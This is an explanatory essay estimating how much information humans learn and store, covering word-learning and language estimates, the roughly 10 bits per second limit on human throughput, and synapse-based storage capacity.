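Four million bits is 0.4 percent of the billion bits Landauer estimated for a lifetime, and the 250,000 bits for faces is 0.025 percent. These counts are low partly because they include only enough information to tell items apart. Fifty bits might let you pick your aunt out of a crowd, but you also know her voice, her opinions and the way to her house.

The counts also leave out knowledge that many items share. A 50-bit description of a face is useful only to someone who already knows how faces vary, so 50 bits is a conditional description length. People presumably learn some of that general knowledge from the faces they see, but counting individual faces misses it. Lists of the words a person knows or the social rules they follow would also leave out shared knowledge.

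Much of what people remember doesn't divide into items. In *How Big Is Human-Memory, or on Being Just Useful Enough*, the neuroscientist Dudai (1997) asked what would count as one item in long-term memory. A childhood holiday could be one item or several hundred. He also doubted that researchers could be sure they were measuring everything in memory rather than only what a person happens to retrieve, and concluded that its capacity was "still an enigma".

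A billion bits is about 250 times the information in a chess master's collection of patterns. If Landauer's total is right, most of what people remember must be things researchers haven't been able to count. The picture experiments show that people can take in information fast enough to accumulate that much, but they don't show how much of it people keep.

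## How much information a native language takes

A native language is a much broader subject than faces or chess positions. Linguists have already sorted it into sounds, words and rules, so it is easier to measure than most of what people know. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the bits in each part and added them up.

Their figure is a Fermi estimate, an order-of-magnitude number reached by multiplying rough guesses. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dropped scraps of paper during a test of the atomic bomb and saw the blast carry them about 8 feet. From that distance, he estimated the explosion at 10,000 tons of TNT, when the true figure was 18,000.

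| Part of the language | Low (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High (bits) | Assumption behind the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 | 40,000 words at 10 bits each |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 40,000 words at 300 bits each |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 words at 2 bits each |
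| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 | 111 sentences with unrelated structures |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 | |

The best guess is that a native language takes 1.56 megabytes of information, or an average of 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. Word meanings make up 96 percent of that, and everything else takes about 60 kilobytes.

### Sounds, word forms and frequencies

To tell "bat" from "pat", a listener relies partly on the delay between the speaker's lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that before learning, a child considers every delay from −200 to 200 milliseconds equally likely (a negative delay means that the vocal cords start first). They use earlier measurements of how precisely adults represent such sounds to calculate that learning the delay for sounds like "b" takes about 5 bits, which is like narrowing the 400-millisecond range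 to a window of 12 or 13 milliseconds. They allow 15 bits for each consonant, to cover three such cues, and 15 bits for each vowel, to cover the resonant frequencies that identify it. Fifty phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, therefore take 750 bits. Even if the true figure were a hundred times larger, their total for the whole language would rise by less than 1 percent.

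Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the information in word forms, the sequences of sounds that make up words, using statistical models that predict each sound in a word. With a model that uses only how common each sound is, an average word takes 43 bits. Models that also use the previous one, two or three sounds reduce this to 33, 24 and 16 bits. Because the estimates fell so steeply, they guessed that the true figure was about 10 bits.

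But the number of bits per word can't fall much below 16. The probabilities of 40,000 different words can't add up to more than 1, so no model can average fewer than log₂ 40,000, or 15.3, bits per word. So 16 is a better guess than 10, though it adds only 240,000 bits to the total. Even at 43 bits per word, which is within the range of 30 to 50 that Landauer once calculated for a phonetic code, word forms would take only 1.7 million bits.

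The figure for word frequencies may be too high. Participants in Mollica and Piantadosi's study chose the wrong word 23.4 percent of the time. That error rate implies four levels of frequency only if people always choose wrong when both words belong to the same level. But people who can't tell two words apart will guess right half the time. If we account for guessing, the error rate implies about two levels, or 1 bit per word, which is Mollica and Piantadosi's low estimate.

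### Narrowing down a meaning

Researchers have no accepted theory of what a person stores when they know what "turkey" means. Mollica and Piantadosi therefore treat meanings as positions in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together.

One of the dimensions might be size. Before a child knows anything about the word "turkey", her uncertainty about the size of the thing it names is a bell curve with standard deviation *R*, wide enough to cover everything from fleas to whales. Learning the word narrows the curve to a smaller standard deviation, *r*, which Mollica and Piantadosi set by the distance from "turkey" to similar words such as "goose". She still won't know exactly how big turkeys are, but she will know to within roughly the difference in size between one kind of bird and the next.

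The number of bits she gains depends on the ratio of *R* to *r*. To estimate it, Mollica and Piantadosi took 10,000 random nouns from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. They compared each noun's distance from far-off words with its distance from near neighbours, and calculated the bits per dimension as

½ log₂(*R*/*r*)

Most of the results fell between 0.5 and 2 bits. The researchers chose 1 bit, which means the far-off words are four times as distant as the neighbours. They used 300 dimensions, following a 1997 study by Landauer and Susan Dumais. Other estimates range from 100 to 500.

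For "turkey", the size dimension then gives 1 bit, which roughly answers the question "Is it bigger than a cat?" Other dimensions might cover whether it is alive, whether it can fly and how strongly people associate it with Christmas dinner, although real dimensions may not be so easy to name. With 300 dimensions, each word takes 300 bits, so 40,000 words take 12 million bits.

The formula for meanings seems to give half as many bits as it should. Halving a range of equally likely positions, or the standard deviation of a bell curve, gives 1 bit, but this formula gives half a bit. The formula that Mollica and Piantadosi use for speech sounds gives the full bit. If they had used log₂(*R*/*r*) for meanings as well, "turkey" would take 600 bits and the whole language 24.5 million, or about 3 megabytes. Their high estimate would rise from 41 million bits to 81 million. The error is tolerable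 in a Fermi estimate and smaller than the uncertainty about the number of dimensions.

The estimate may also be too high, because the 300 dimensions probably overlap. Most things with feathers also have beaks and lay eggs, so a child who learns that turkeys have feathers can guess that they have beaks and lay eggs too. A meaning would then take fewer bits. One way to check how many is to look at engineers' attempts to compress the lists of numbers that represent words in language models. But Mollica and Piantadosi point out that people may know a word's meaning more precisely than the distance to its nearest neighbour suggests, in which case their estimate is too low.

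### Matching words to ready-made meanings

The low estimate for word meanings assumes that children are born with all the concepts and only have to match words to them, an extreme view that the philosopher Jerry Fodor favoured. The first word could go with any of 40,000 concepts, the next with any of the remaining 39,999, and so on, which gives 40,000! possible ways to match them. Picking out the right one takes log₂(40,000!), or 553,809 bits. An adult who points at an accordion and names it supplies the first 15.3 of those bits by ruling out the other 39,999 concepts.

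Mollica and Piantadosi were surprised that this result was of a similar order of magnitude to their best guess. But 12 million is 22 times 553,809, and the corrected formula widens the gap to 43 times. Both methods multiply by the same 40,000 words, so they differ only in their estimates of bits per word, which are 300 and 14.

Fourteen bits are enough to pick a concept from a ready-made list, whereas 300 bits can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ positions. Nearly all of these positions have no English word, such as a turkey-sized bird that lives underground and eats rubber. Someone who knows what a turkey is knows that turkeys don't live underground or eat rubber, but on Fodor's view they never had to rule this out as a child.

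A blog post about the article, *How much information is in a language?*, rejects the idea that all these meanings exist before language. Babies may well have concepts for "mother", "red", "water" and "hot" before they learn the words, but the post argues that people need language to construct the meanings of many other words. A baby is unlikely, for instance, to have a concept of a mortgage before learning the word. Mollica and Piantadosi use this assumption only for their low estimate, so the objection doesn't affect the 12 million bits.

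The post also objects that the estimate includes nothing for learning the dimensions themselves. The 300 bits can locate "turkey" only for someone who already knows what the dimensions are, and the 50-bit description of a face has the same limitation. The missing amount could be modest, because a person learns the dimensions once and then uses them for every word. If each dimension took as many bits as a 500-word page of English, all 300 would take 750,000 bits and add 6 percent to the total. But a page of English is useful only to someone who already understands English, so the real amount could be much higher. Some of it, such as learning to see colours and judge sizes, would belong to perception rather than language.

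### Knowing English and knowing about turkeys

Mollica explained what the estimate covers by using the example of a turkey. He said, in remarks quoted by ZME Science, that a person who hears the word can answer whether a turkey can fly and whether it can walk. By that standard, a good deal of the 12 million bits is knowledge about the world, though someone who wrongly believes that no turkey can fly still uses the word correctly.

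People can use a word correctly while knowing even less than that. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recall the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. She can still talk about elms because experts in her community know the difference. But since she can't distinguish "elm" from its nearest neighbour, the estimate overstates what she knows.

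Piantadosi said in Live Science's *Your Brain Needs 1.5 MB of Storage to Master Your Native Language* that bilingual people probably don't have to store twice as many bits, because word meanings can be very similar across languages. If the meanings matched exactly, a Spanish speaker learning English would need to learn only new sounds, word forms, frequencies and syntax, and which new words go with the meanings she already knows. By Mollica and Piantadosi's figures, that comes to about 1 million bits. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* quotes an older figure of 4 million bits for knowledge of a foreign language, which would allow for some meanings that don't match.

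So perhaps a million bits are specific to English, and the other 11 million or more describe concepts that a speaker of another language would mostly share. The boundary is not always clear. To know what "cruel" means, for instance, a child has to learn something about what other people condemn.

Speakers of the same language don't all have the same concepts. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of common nouns such as "penguin" that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for each noun among 100 people. The researchers estimated that the whole population has 10 to 30 meanings for each noun, and found that people assume others share their own. Picking one variant out of 30 takes about 5 bits, which is small compared with a meaning of 300 bits. There may be further differences within each variant, but people can evidently communicate without resolving them.

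### How many words people know, and what the count omits

The estimates for word forms, meanings and frequencies all assume a vocabulary of 40,000 words. Mollica and Piantadosi chose this number as a compromise between several counts, which ranged from 12,000 to 80,000 depending on what researchers treated as a separate word.

*How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) supports a similar number. It estimates that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 lemmas, or dictionary forms, so that "walk" and "walked" count once. The lowest 5 percent know about 27,000 and the highest 5 percent about 52,000. At 312 bits for the form, meaning and frequency of each word, these vocabularies amount to 8.4 to 16.2 million bits. People learn another 6,000 lemmas between the ages of 20 and 60, which would add 1.9 million bits. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* suggests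 that Catalan speakers know about 22,000 words at 18 and over 28,000 at 75, but the difference from English may come from the test rather than the speakers.

Counting lemmas separately probably exaggerates what people have to learn, because anyone who knows "happy" can work out most of what "unhappy" and "happiness" mean. Brysbaert and colleagues trace the 42,000 lemmas and a further 4,200 expressions to 11,100 word families. If each family and each expression takes 312 bits and the other members of a family take none, the total falls to under 5 million bits. Brysbaert and colleagues also note that some of this knowledge may be as shallow as knowing that a word exists, which takes far less than 300 bits.

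Idioms could raise the total again. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that an average adult understands 25,000 of them. At 312 bits each, they would take 7.8 million bits. But "kick the bucket" means much the same as "die", and English speakers already know all three words, so an idiom may take only a few dozen bits.

Mollica and Piantadosi acknowledge that they leave out several other kinds of knowledge, including which words tend to go together. English speakers say "heavy rain" but "strong wind", and the meanings of the words don't fully explain why. If people knew ten such partners for each of 40,000 words, and picking each partner took 15 bits, word combinations would add 6 million bits. This figure is a guess, and much of the knowledge would overlap. In Mollica and Piantadosi's example, someone who knows that "Mary walks" is a likely phrase can infer that "John walks" is too.

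The estimates also leave out tone of voice, the accents and habits of particular speakers, and pragmatics, which is knowledge of how people use language in context. A child has to learn when using a first name is friendly and when it is rude, and that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request. Researchers would need a list of the possible rules to count this knowledge in bits, and nobody has formalised one well enough for pragmatics.

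Nobody seems to have published a complete recount since 2019. The largest of these corrections leave a range from about 5 million bits, counting word families and using the published formula, to 25 million, counting lemmas and using the corrected formula.

### Why syntax comes to only 700 bits

Syntax is the set of rules for combining words into sentences. Mollica and Piantadosi count only the information a speaker needs to group the words in a sentence correctly, so that they don't have to choose between rival theories of grammar.

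In "Bill met John", the last two words belong together, while in "Jill's sister cried", the first two do. If every group divides into two parts, a three-word sentence has only these two possible groupings, so choosing the right one takes 1 bit. The number of groupings rises quickly with sentence length. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, and choosing the right one takes about 14 bits.

Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 examples from a syntax textbook, which cover a wide range of constructions, and got a total of 697 bits. They used this sample because counting every sentence a person could understand would count the same rules repeatedly, and they assumed that the examples share no structure. For the low estimate, they treated only half the words in each sentence as part of a new structure. For the high estimate, they assumed that linguists could find twice as many independent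 sentences.

The total of 697 bits may contain a small error. In an earlier draft of the article, *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi gave 9.7 bits for the 11-word sentence because they used the natural logarithm instead of the logarithm to base 2. The published article corrects this example but gives the same total. If that total also comes from natural logarithms, it should be about 1,000 bits.

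The figure is small mainly because it covers only grouping. A speaker also knows that "cried" is a verb, and that "I gave the museum a painting" sounds fine while "I donated the museum a painting" sounds odd. Sorting 40,000 words into eight parts of speech could take up to 3 bits per word, or 120,000 bits in all. If we count this as knowledge of words rather than syntax, then the figure for syntax is small partly because of how we define syntax. Even with the extra 120,000 bits, syntax would be about 1 percent of the whole.

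### What children hear and what they keep

Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20. Estimates for young children are consistent with this. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) puts the rate at 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years, which would come to 95 million over 20 years. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million by age three. Later, reading for an hour a day at the ordinary speed of 238 words a minute would roughly double the daily figure of 13,000.

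To compare this with the 12.5 million bits that people supposedly store, we need to know how much information the words carry. *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) measured about 40 bits per clause in English stories, of which about 20 concerned the meaning rather than the exact wording. Clauses averaged 45 characters, so each character carried about 0.9 bits and each word about 5. At that rate, 30 to 400 million words carry 150 million to 2 billion bits. The 12.5 million bits stored would be 0.6 to 8 percent of that.

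The comparison is rough, because 5 bits per word is how much information a story gives someone who already knows English. A child learns about English itself from whatever she hears that surprises her but wouldn't surprise an adult. She also learns from what she sees while people are talking, such as someone pointing at a turkey.

Learning nearly 2,000 bits a day about a language is unremarkable in terms of quantity, though Mollica and Piantadosi describe it as a remarkable feat. It amounts to six new words a day, and it would take 16 minutes at the 2 bits a second that Landauer found in memory experiments. The corrected formula raises the time to about half an hour.

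The children's achievement lies more in how they get the information. Landauer's subjects studied material chosen by an experimenter, while children have to work out the meanings of thousands of words from ordinary talk, most of which repeats words they already know. If they hear 13,000 words a day, they keep about a seventh of a bit per word.

### The dispute over innate knowledge

Nativists think that children are born with substantial knowledge of how language works, and empiricists think that they learn most of it. The two sides have argued mainly about syntax, which Mollica and Piantadosi think is a mistake. They estimate that all of syntax takes less information than the meanings of a few words, and that children who learn it in their first five years need only one bit every two or three days. They conclude that any innate knowledge specific to language probably helps children learn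 what words mean, and they think neither side has a workable theory of how children do this.

But the number of bits in a rule doesn't measure how hard it is to learn. The linguistics blog post *the significant gaps in pos argument* (2018) explains that the nativist argument concerns what children can infer from the speech they hear. The post argues that this speech is consistent with many grammars besides the one children end up with. One bit is enough to choose between two grammars, but if every sentence a child hears fits both, she can listen for years without getting that bit.

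Yes-or-no questions are the standard example. To turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simple sentences such as "The boy is happy" might conclude that the first "is" moves, and would then say "Is the boy who tall is happy?" Children very rarely make this mistake. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that neural networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children favored questions that followed the order of the words rather than the structure of the sentence.

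This doesn't prove that children are born with the right rule. American children hear 10 to 33 million words by age three, while the networks had slightly fewer than 10 million, all as text. Other programs may do better. Piantadosi and a colleague reported one that learned a variety of grammars from small amounts of data. Kodner, Caplan and Yang (2022), in *Another model not for the learning of language*, called the results striking but objected that a much simpler model, which tracks only short runs of neighbouring symbols, could also do well on some of the examples.

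Word learning may also depend on abilities that current language models lack. Frank found that children's vocabularies grow faster as they hear more language, but language models' vocabularies do not, even when the models train on speech to children. He suggests that children become more efficient at learning from what they hear.

That efficiency could be innate, or it could come from the words a child already knows. A child who understands "chicken" and "goose" needs to learn much less to understand "turkey" than a child who has never heard of birds. If known words help in this way, later words take fewer than 300 bits each. Mollica and Piantadosi can't distinguish these explanations, because they start from a learner with no particular expectations about what words mean. Any expectations children are born with would reduce the 12 million bits they have to learn, but nobody has measured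 by how much.

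## Limits set by how fast people take in information

Any information people aren't born with has to reach them through their senses. If a person takes in at most *R* bits a second and lives for *T* seconds, she can't learn more than *R* × *T* bits about the world, however good her memory is. Reasoning from what she already knows adds almost nothing to this limit.

This argument gives only an upper limit, but it needs less evidence than Landauer's estimate or the count for English, because it doesn't depend on how fast people forget or what the meaning of "turkey" consists of. *R* is the difficult number to estimate. Published values range from about 10 bits a second to about a billion, depending on whether researchers measure what a person does or what the eyes receive.

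### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister collected the low values. One comes from a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is 10 keystrokes, or 10 bits, a second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explains that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of them takes 10 bits.

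Typists slow down sharply when the letters are random, so the limit seems to be on information rather than keystrokes. If finger speed set the limit, the typist should be able to type random letters as quickly as ordinary text, which would come to 47 bits a second.

Memory competitions measure intake more directly, because competitors don't have to produce anything while they are looking. In Speed Cards, they memorise the order of a shuffled 52-card deck. There are 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so knowing the order takes 226 bits. The world-record holder in 2018 inspected the deck for 12.74 seconds, which gives 17.7 bits a second. Recall began five minutes after the deck first appeared, so the record holder had to remember the order for several minutes.

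Zheng and Meister list a dozen activities in all:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
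| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Most of these estimates are within about a factor of two of 10 bits a second, but other experiments have given lower figures. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated that people's capacity to direct their attention is only 3 to 4 bits a second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits a second for people using an ordinary mouse.

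The table's figure for speech comes from a study of 17 languages that, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, ignored much of the redundancy in what people say. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word of English conversation was from the words before it, and found a rate of 13 bits a second, a third of the earlier figure. Even this may be too high, because listeners can also use gestures and other cues that the model didn't have.

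The figure for objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Most of the 50 participants recognised two. If each drawing could have shown any of 1,000 familiar things, two drawings carry 20 bits, and dividing by half a second gives 40 bits a second. But people can go on thinking about a picture after it disappears, and if recognition took a full second, the rate would be 20 bits a second.

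A reader's eyes stop for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time and cover seven to nine letters at each stop, which is 28 to 45 characters a second. At 1 bit per character, which already allows for the predictability of English, that is 28 to 45 bits a second. Speed readers can reach about 60 characters a second, but they understand less of what they read, so ordinary readers are probably not far below the maximum.

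At least one of the low entries, 7 bits a second for Tetris, also looks wrong. The T-shaped piece can go in 36 places, counting its four orientations, so each placement carries up to 5.2 bits. Zheng and Meister say that the best players place three or four pieces a second, which comes to 16 to 21 bits a second. The average of 10 is therefore a fair summary of what people do in demanding tasks, but it isn't a maximum.

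### The lifetime bound

Zheng and Meister set a limit on learning by imagining someone who takes in information at the rate of a Speed Cards champion, never sleeps and lives for 100 years. A century has 3.2 billion seconds, so at 10 bits a second this person acquires about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes (a gigabyte is 8 billion bits).

The champion's rate was 17.7 bits a second, which would give 7 gigabytes. Forty bits a second, roughly the rate for reading, would give 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, or 16 gigabytes. A person who lives for 70 years and sleeps eight hours a night would take in a little under half of any of these amounts. Even 16 gigabytes is only about 1/4,000 of Zheng and Meister's figure for what the synapses could hold.

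Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is 3 percent of the lower of the two upper limits and less than 1 percent of the higher one. Smith's estimate of 10 billion bits is also below both, so the limits don't show which estimate is right. They do rule out the 10¹³ bits that Smith calculated for Elizabeth, the teacher who reportedly memorised pictures of random dots.

Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment that seems to involve the same woman. She looked at pictures of 10,000 dots for two minutes each, and to remember them she would have had to take in nearly 100 bits a second. They doubt the report, partly because signals from the two eyes first merge at an early stage of visual processing. To combine a remembered picture with one in front of her, she would have had to feed the memory back into that stage, or store it there. They also point out that such a startling claim should have led to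 many more experiments, but no supporting reports have appeared.

Their other example is an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter ride. Suppose he remembers 1,000 buildings correctly and each could have had any of 1,000 styles. That is 10,000 bits from a 45-minute flight, or 4 bits a second. His drawings seem to contain far more because viewers can't tell how many of the details he made up.

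Ordinary people presumably stay well below the bound. Zheng and Meister note that people reach their maximum rates only under professional or competitive pressure, and most of life is less demanding than that.

### What the eyes receive

The sensory stream is far larger. Zheng and Meister estimate it at a billion bits a second, based on 270 bits a second for each cone in the eye. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, so each reading can signal roughly 100 levels, or 6.6 bits. A cone can give about 40 independent readings a second. Together, the cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second.

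The eye sends much less than this to the brain. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fires 50 times a second and each impulse carries 2 bits, the optic nerve transmits 100 million bits a second, which Zheng and Meister treat as an upper limit. Xie and Alanwar describe an estimate of 10 million, which researchers reached by recording from guinea pig retinas and scaling up to the human eye. Sensory input therefore carries between a million and 100 million times as much information as behaviour, depending on where we measure the input.

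The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used the size of this stream to argue that language is a narrow source of information. In Xie and Alanwar's version of the argument, a person takes in less than 12 bytes a second through language, while a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as the text in the largest training sets for language models.

LeCun's total is plausible as a count of data. For a young child awake 12 hours a day, it works out to about 130 million bits a second, close to Zheng and Meister's limit for the optic nerve. The guinea-pig figure would put the child's data at about four times what a language model gets from text, rather than 50 times.

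But the comparison is about how much raw material a child has to learn from, and most of that material isn't retained. Much of it is repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives billions of bits, but almost all of those after the first second are predictable. People also don't retain most of what is new. In the experiment with 2,500 photographs of objects, one eye's cones could have transmitted 18 trillion bits during the slide show, while people's scores implied that they remembered at most 44,500, or about one bit in 400 million. The test didn't cover everything they might have remembered, but no plausible correction would account for a difference that large.

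People born blind receive none of this visual data. Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's judgments of the shape, texture and size of animals nevertheless largely agree with those of sighted people, and that the two groups differ most over colour. Blind people learn these things mainly from language. So a few bytes of language a second can supply much of some kinds of knowledge about what things look like that sighted people get from millions of bytes of visual data a second.

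Knight makes a similar calculation for conscious experience. He allows 200,000 bits for everything a person perceives at one moment and 15 such moments a second, which gives 9.5 × 10¹⁵ bits in 100 years. This is 300,000 times Zheng and Meister's bound for the same lifespan. It is also more than three times Knight's figure for the brain's capacity, but that would be a problem only if people had to store every moment they experienced.

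### Learning without noticing

Zheng and Meister's bound may be too low. A typist's speed shows that she takes in at least 10 bits a second, but she may also take in things that have nothing to do with typing, and might later remember that a phone rang or that the room smelled of paint. To be a ceiling on learning, *R* has to include everything that leaves a trace in memory.

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in a billion bits a second. If one bit in a million left a lasting trace, a person would gain 1,000 bits a second. Over 70 years of waking life, that comes to about 180 gigabytes, nearly 50 times their bound on lifetime learning.

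Zheng and Meister have good reasons to think that the leak is small for conscious perception. People's vision is coarse outside a small area around the point they are looking at, even though they feel that they see the whole scene in sharp detail. Anyone can check this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to name the letters a few words away. Zheng and Meister also suggest asking guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the table. The guests can't describe most of what they thought they were seeing.

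Unconscious processing is a more serious difficulty. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the calculation leaves out the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would produce "a vastly higher bit rate". He thought the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who praised the work in Scientific American, described it as a speed limit on conscious thoughts.

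Sauerbrei developed his objection with Andrew Pruszynski in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the two argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Xie and Alanwar accept this restriction and apply the limit of 10 bits a second only to language, reading and deliberate choice.

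In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) examines how much faster people could communicate through a device connected to the brain, and similarly suggests that 10 bits a second measures only the slowest and most compressed part of behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires her to position her fingers, steady her grip and correct for slips, but Zheng and Meister count only the decision. She manages the rest through trained movements, the spinal cord and the feel of the cube.

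However, using information at a high rate to control movement doesn't necessarily mean learning at a high rate. When someone stumbles on a kerb, signals from her ankles and inner ears help her stay upright, but a minute later she may be no better at walking than before. An adult who has walked for decades must use a great deal of this information without keeping any. So Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection raises the upper limit on how much people could learn, but doesn't show that they learn more.

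When people learn a skill, they keep some of the information they don't consciously notice. Jiang describes learning to ride a bicycle as a long series of errors that the rider senses and corrects, until her body and the bicycle settle into a stable pattern. Suppose this takes her ten hours. At 10 bits a second, she could learn at most 360,000 bits. If her corrections draw on 1,000 bits a second that she never consciously notices, the limit is 36 million bits, about three times the best guess for learning all of English. We don't know which figure is closer, or whether learning to ride a bicycle takes anything like either amount.

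### What the kittens learned

Zheng and Meister anticipated part of this objection. They agree that experience could shape the brain without passing through conscious perception, but say nobody has made a convincing proposal for how it could do so in large quantities. Their test case is an experiment in which researchers raised kittens in a room painted with vertical black and white stripes, and the kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit the room.

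A kitten can tilt its head, so Zheng and Meister assume that it saw edges at angles up to 20 degrees either side of vertical. In an ordinary environment it would see edges at all angles across 180 degrees. Even if its brain adapted perfectly to the narrower range of 40 degrees, they argue, it learned only

log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits

This count is minimal. Two bits are enough to identify roughly which quarter of the full range the stripes occupied. If the kitten's brain registered the middle of the stripes' range to the nearest 5 degrees, it distinguished 36 possibilities, which takes about 5 bits, and the width of the range might take a few more. The total is still around 10 bits for months of visual experience, so this objection to the formula doesn't show that the kitten learned a lot.

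The number is small because every part of a scene contains roughly the same mixture of edge angles, so the brain doesn't have to learn the mixture separately for each point. Zheng and Meister explain that the eye is built to take advantage of this. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and cells of one type connect in the same way across the whole field of view. A single chemical or genetic change can therefore adjust thousands of circuits at once.

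Faces don't have this property. Learning what your aunt looks like tells you little about what your dentist looks like, so the information adds up from one face to the next. By the earlier estimate, 5,000 familiar faces take 75,000 to 250,000 bits, far more than the kitten learned about stripes. Perceptual learning can therefore involve much more than a few bits. But at 10 bits a second, a person could take in 250,000 bits in seven hours, so the total for faces is still well below the limit.

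People may also learn voices and speech sounds without being set a task or studying, as infants presumably do. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which infants of six months could distinguish sounds that their own language treats as the same, but had mostly lost the ability by 12 months. Between those ages, Japanese infants become worse at telling English "r" from "l", while American infants become better. Yet Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that all the sounds of a language amount to only 750 bits. Recognising individual speakers must add to that, perhaps by as much per person as recognising faces does.

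The argument from the kittens is weakest for movement. A correction that steadies the left ankle does little for the right wrist, and the correction needed depends on the weight of the limb and the strength of the muscles. Jiang points out that copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another would work only if it also suited the second pianist's hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. That suggests a skilled player has learned a great many details about her own body and instrument, though nobody seems to have counted them. At Zheng and Meister's rate, she could take in up to 360 million bits in 10,000 hours of practice. It is not known whether she needs more than that or only a small fraction of it.

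## How much the brain's synapses could store

Learning must leave a physical change in the body, and most neuroscientists look for that change in the synapses. If we knew how many synapses a person had and how many states each could be in, we could calculate the most information the synapses could store without knowing what the person had learned.

Early estimates of the brain's storage capacity were based on little anatomical evidence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing gave a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and leaned towards the lower values. He thought people used only a small fraction of this for higher kinds of thinking and most of it for keeping visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to pass for a human in conversation, at least with a blind questioner. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2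 × 10⁹ bits. His figure of 10⁹ bits was a guess, but it matches Landauer's estimate from learning and forgetting experiments.

In *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann estimated that a person's memory holds more than 10²⁰ bits over a lifetime. He multiplied 10 billion nerve cells by 14 bits a second for each cell and 2 billion seconds of life, assuming that people never truly forget anything. To store that much, each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would have to hold over a million bits, but measurements suggest that a synapse holds about five.

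### Twenty-six sizes of synapse

At a typical synapse, an axon, which carries one nerve cell's outgoing signals, meets a dendrite, a branch that receives signals for another cell. Many dendrites are covered in tiny bulbs called spines. A synapse on a larger spine usually has a stronger effect, so a spine's size is a rough measure of its synapse's strength. The number of useful sizes depends on how precisely the brain can set them.

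Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely synaptic strength is set by comparing pairs of synapses that one axon forms on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have the same sending and receiving cells and have had the same signals. If activity sets their strength, they should end up the same size, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

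The researchers used electron microscope images from three adult male rats, showing area CA1 of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories. In one rat, they reconstructed a block of tissue 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre, which contained 449 synapses and 287 complete spines. They found ten suitable pairs in that block and seven more in the other two rats. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation of the spine heads' volumes was only 8.3 percent of their average. Synapses from the same axon onto different dendrites matched no better than random pairs.

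The spine heads varied 60-fold in volume. Bartol and colleagues asked how many sizes would fit into this range if an ideal observer had to tell each size from the next 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With 8.3 percent variation, each size has to be about 17 percent larger than the one below it. The number of sizes is then

*N* = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

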